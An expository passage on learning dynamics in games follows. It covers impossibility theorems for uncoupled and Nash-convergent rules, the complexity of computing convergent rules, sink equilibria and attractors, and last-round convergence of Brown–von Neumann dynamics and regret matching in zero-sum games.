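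One proof uses a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each player chooses between two actions, A and B, and wants to differ from the next player, with player 1 coming after player 3. Player i loses nothing if she succeeds, 1 if both choose A, and a number a_i close to 1 if both choose B. In the only equilibrium, each player makes the one before her indifferent between A and B, so player 1 chooses A with probability a_3/(1 + a_3), player 2 with probability a_1/(1 + a_1), and player 3 with probability a_2/(1 + a_2). If all the a_i equal 1, every probability is 1/2.

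Changing only a_3 moves the equilibrium to (y, 1/2, 1/2), where y can be any number near 1/2. A convergent rule must be at rest there, so player 1 does not adjust her strategy. Her loss function is the same as in the original game and her rule is uncoupled, so she does not adjust at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game either. Because this holds for every y near 1/2, the partial derivative of her rate of change with respect to her own probability is zero at the original equilibrium. This derivative is a diagonal entry of the matrix of partial derivatives.

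The same argument applies to players 2 and 3, so every diagonal entry is zero. The eigenvalues therefore sum to zero, but their sum would have to be negative if the equilibrium were stable in the required sense. So no uncoupled rule can make the equilibrium stable in that sense.

In the other proof, two players each pick a point in a disc. Each tries to match a function of the other's point, and near the centre this function doubles the point's distance from the centre. The best responses therefore lead outwards, and the matrix again has an eigenvalue with a positive real part.

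This does not contradict convergence in congestion games, because they are a special family and small changes to the losses usually produce a game outside it. Hart and Mas-Colell note that in two-player zero-sum games and potential games, a player can infer something about the other's loss function from her own, and uncoupled rules do converge there. They also cite a 1999 result by Alexander Vasin that, for two populations, no rule based only on each action's loss at the current state converges in all games.

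Players who know their own losses and everyone's strategies can check whether they are at an equilibrium, as Aumann and Brandenburger showed, but reaching one is harder. Some uncoupled rules reach correlated equilibria in every finite game, and low-regret rules reach coarse correlated equilibria. Foster and Young constructed an uncoupled rule that stays close to Nash equilibrium most of the time but leaves every neighbourhood of it infinitely often.

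Uncoupled procedures can do more when players experiment at random and remember recent rounds. In their 2006 sequel, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that when a game has a pure equilibrium, an uncoupled procedure that remembers only the last two rounds can converge to a pure equilibrium with probability one. They describe such procedures as searches, which may take a long time.

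### A game whose equilibria form a loop

The theorem on uncoupled rules leaves open what a rule could do if it used everybody's loss functions. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, allow this and still find a game in which no rule converges in a strong sense. They consider any deterministic rule, in continuous or discrete time, in which the next state depends continuously on the present one and nothing else. Nash equilibria must be stationary. They call such a rule Nash convergent if there is a continuous function V that

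- strictly falls along play from every state that is not an equilibrium;
- has the same value at all equilibria that belong to the same connected set.

A function of this kind proves convergence in congestion games, where the potential decreases under Brown and von Neumann's rule at every state that is not an equilibrium and is constant on the set of equilibria. Conley's theorem guarantees that such a function exists whenever the only chain recurrent states are the equilibria.

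The game comes from Kohlberg and Mertens. Both players have the same three actions, and the losses of either player, shifted by a constant, are:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Play B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Play C | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The game has six pure equilibria: (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's action. That player is indifferent between the two actions, so every mixture of them is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed loop of six straight edges in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies.

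Suppose this game had a Nash-convergent rule. V would be smallest on the loop, and after enough time the rule would carry every strategy pair into a thin tube around the loop. Because the strategy space has no holes, a disc can be stretched across the loop. After the same time, the rule would have moved the whole disc into the tube, and the disc's edge would still be the loop, because equilibria do not move. But no disc inside the tube can span the loop, because the loop goes around the tube's hole. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, which records the holes in the region around an attracting set.

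The equilibria of a congestion game form a convex set, which has no hole, so the obstacle does not arise there.

Milionis and colleagues discuss an example that shows why the second condition on V matters. In a flow on a disc, each point (x, y) moves straight up at speed 1 − x² − y². Every point on the rim is stationary, and every other solution climbs from one point of the rim to another. All solutions converge to the rim, yet no V satisfies both conditions, because V would have to be lower at the top of the rim than at the bottom. Small jumps along the rim lead back down, so every point of the disc is chain recurrent. The same difficulty arises for the circle whose left half is stationary.

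*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) therefore separates three requirements. The weakest is that play from every state converges to some Nash equilibrium. The second adds that some function decreases at every state that is not an equilibrium. The strongest adds that this function is constant on each connected set of equilibria. The 2023 theorem rules out only the strongest, and a simple rule meets the other two in every game. The rule moves play in a straight line towards one equilibrium chosen in advance, and the decreasing function is the distance to that equilibrium.

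The simple rule meets even the strongest requirement in almost all games. Almost all two-player games are nondegenerate, meaning that no mixed strategy that uses k actions has more than k best responses. The Kohlberg–Mertens game is degenerate because all three actions are best responses to B. Nondegenerate games have finitely many equilibria, so no connected set of equilibria contains more than one, and the third requirement adds nothing.

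With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an ε-equilibrium is a state in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, the ε-equilibria still surround a hole for ε up to at least 0.09, and the hole closes somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12. While the hole exists, no rule can have every ε-equilibrium as a stationary state and converge to the set of them in the strong sense. The same is true of every game close enough to this one, so the result is no longer limited to exceptional games. However, requiring every ε-equilibrium to be stationary is a strong condition.

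The theorem does not cover random rules. Even a rule that jumps to a random state every round eventually lands near an equilibrium. The theorem covers rules with memory, such as Hedge with a decreasing learning rate, only if the state includes the remembered quantities, and the proof then needs further assumptions.

### The cost of computing a convergent rule

A rule that heads straight for a chosen equilibrium is a poor model of learning, because the players must know the equilibrium before they start. Biggar and colleagues ask whether every rule that converges to Nash equilibrium in all games must be hard to compute at each step. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is complete for the complexity class PPAD, which means that every problem in the class reduces to it. Computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. That would not make each step hard to compute,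 because a rule could have easy steps and take exponentially many of them to converge.

The straight-line rule moves directly toward an equilibrium, so its direction of movement at any state determines a line that contains one. In a two-player game, the equilibrium conditions along that line are quadratic inequalities in a single variable, which can be solved by sorting their roots. If the direction could be computed in polynomial time, then so could an equilibrium, and P would equal PPAD.

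Biggar and colleagues also build a rule that divides the strategy space into regions and leads play in each towards a different equilibrium. If this rule could be computed quickly, a random test would show whether a game has more than one equilibrium. Deciding this is NP-hard, so NP would equal RP, the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms solve with errors on one side only. Their most general result covers any rule that comes with a function V that decreases along play. If both the rule and V were easy to compute, every problem in PPAD would also be solvable by following local improvements, and PPAD would equal a class it contains, called CLS.

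They conjecture that, unless P = PPAD, no rule is both easy to compute at each step and convergent in all games. They also show why a proof is hard to find. An adversary can answer polynomially many questions about a supposed rule with tiny steps of Brown and von Neumann's rule, and afterwards extend those answers to a full rule that does converge. Anyone can compute these steps from the game, so the answers give no information about the equilibrium.

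### Predicting where play goes instead

Because learning need not reach equilibrium, *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposes treating the chain recurrent set of a learning rule as the solution of a game. In rock-paper-scissors this set contains every state, so it gives no prediction. Later work concentrates on attractors, which are sets that draw in all play that starts nearby.

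Attractors are difficult to compute from a differential equation, so researchers look for them in the preference graph. Each node is a combination of pure actions, and an arrow leads from one combination to another if a single player can make the switch without lowering their own payoff. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations that no arrow leaves and in which a path of arrows leads from each combination to every other. A single combination is a sink equilibrium exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

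Jordan's game shows how well this can work. Write the three players' actions in a row. Six of the eight combinations form a cycle,

AAB → BAB → BAA → BBA → ABA → ABB → AAB,

in which exactly one player wants to change at each point. AAA and BBB lead into the cycle, which is the game's only sink equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, play that starts near the cycle converges to it. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved in 2026 that every cycle with a single way out of each point, leading to the next, attracts play in this way.

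Papadimitriou and Piliouras had conjectured that the smallest attractors of the replicator equation correspond to the sink equilibria in all games. In two-player rock-paper-scissors, one can get from any of the nine combinations to any other by following the arrows, and no region smaller than the whole space attracts play. Abbadi and colleagues extend this to the family of no-regret rules that includes Hedge, in continuous time. The pure combinations in any attractor form a set that no arrow leaves, so if every combination can be reached from every other, the only attractor is the whole space.

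The converse fails, since Biggar and Papadimitriou found sink equilibria that are not attractors because they contain a "local source", a point from which play moves away. Abbadi and colleagues show that a subgame, the set that results from restricting each player to some of her actions, attracts nearby play exactly when no arrow of the graph leaves it. This condition is not sufficient for other sets. They construct a game with three players and two actions each in which no arrow leaves a certain set, but play that starts close to it drifts to the opposite side of the strategy space.

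The graph records which deviations raise a player's payoff, but not by how much. The sizes of these gains matter when several players deviate at once, and Abbadi and colleagues give a condition on the payoffs that guarantees an attractor for any number of players. They describe it as a generalisation of pure Nash equilibrium from single strategy combinations to sets of them. The condition is not necessary, since some of the cycles that Biggar and Papadimitriou cover do not satisfy it. It remains open whether every sink equilibrium without a local source is an attractor, because the three-player counterexample contains a mixed local source.

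### Rules whose last round converges in zero-sum games

The theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell does not rule out convergence in two-player zero-sum games, so the learning rule can still be changed to make play itself converge. The average strategies already converge under any no-regret rule, but storing them takes extra memory in a large game, and if the losses change over time, the averages still reflect old ones.

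Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, return to Brown and von Neumann's rule. Its Lyapunov function is again Γ = ½Σ_a k_a², where k_a is the amount by which action a's loss falls below the average, or zero. With S for the sum of the k_a, in zero-sum games

dΓ/dt = −2SΓ.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why Γ falls. Players switching to better actions change which action has the advantage, but this contributes nothing to dΓ/dt, for the same reason that solutions of the replicator equation circle. Players leave each action in proportion to its share, which shrinks every advantage at the rate S. With half the population on rock and a quarter on each of the other actions, only paper beats the average, by 0.25, and Γ falls at a rate of half its current value per unit of time.

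Since S² is at least 2Γ, the derivative is at most −2√2 Γ^(3/2), and Γ falls at least as fast as 1/t² in continuous time. For discrete rounds with exact losses and steps proportional to t^(−2/3), Zhang and Stella prove that Γ is of order t^(−2/3). Because Γ is a sum of squares, the advantages shrink like t^(−1/3), so halving them takes eight times as many rounds.

If the observed losses have random errors with standard deviation σ, an action that is only as good as the average looks better than it about half the time. The rule reacts to errors that make an action look better and ignores those that make it look worse, so the errors do not cancel. With n actions, Zhang and Stella bound the eventual value of Γ by ½(n − 1)√n·σ with probability one, and no choice of shrinking steps removes this bias.

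The main competing method adds a pull towards a reference strategy, which makes the game strictly monotone. It moves the reference now and then so that the equilibrium of the altered game approaches the true one. Whoever runs it has to choose how strong the pull is and how often the reference moves. In a rock-paper-scissors game whose payoffs kept changing, Zhang and Stella found that this method oscillated widely while Brown and von Neumann's rule stayed close to equilibrium.

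Another approach keeps the no-regret rule and makes it look one step ahead. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors population first works out the state that an ordinary Hedge step would reach, and then takes the step from its present state with the losses of that predicted state. Near the equilibrium an ordinary step multiplies D by 1 + γ²/12, but the two-stage step multiplies it by

1 − γ²/12 + γ⁴/144,

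which is below 1 for every γ up to about 3.5. With γ = 1, D halves about every nine rounds. Steps of 1/t would spoil this, because their squares have a finite sum and D would stop falling before it reached zero.

Regret matching, the rule used in the strongest poker programs, has a version that looks ahead in this way. In the basic rule, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to her accumulated regret for not having played it, if that regret is positive. Even in an improved version, the strategies played from round to round fail to converge in one game with three actions per player. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, study a variant that adds the look-ahead and needs no step size. Its effective step is the inverse of the size of the accumulated regrets, so a new round changes the strategy less when those regrets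 are larger.

Li and Huang prove that this size never decreases and converges to a finite limit. The step therefore converges to a positive constant, whereas the theory for congestion games requires it to shrink to zero. If both players use the rule and see exact losses, play converges to a single Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, even when the game has many equilibria.

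The speed of convergence depends on the game. Near a unique equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks by a constant factor per round if the limiting step times σ is below 1, where σ is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix, restricted to the actions in use and centred on the value of the game. This condition has the same form as the limit on γ in the two-stage Hedge calculation. Li and Huang have not proved that it always holds, but they tested 216 random games, and it held in all 184 where they could determine the limiting step. The median ratio of predicted to measured speed was 1.000.

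Cai and co-authors proved in 2024 that when an algorithm retains all past regrets, the strategies it plays in the last round can converge arbitrarily slowly on some zero-sum games. Such algorithms therefore have no uniform rate of last-round convergence.
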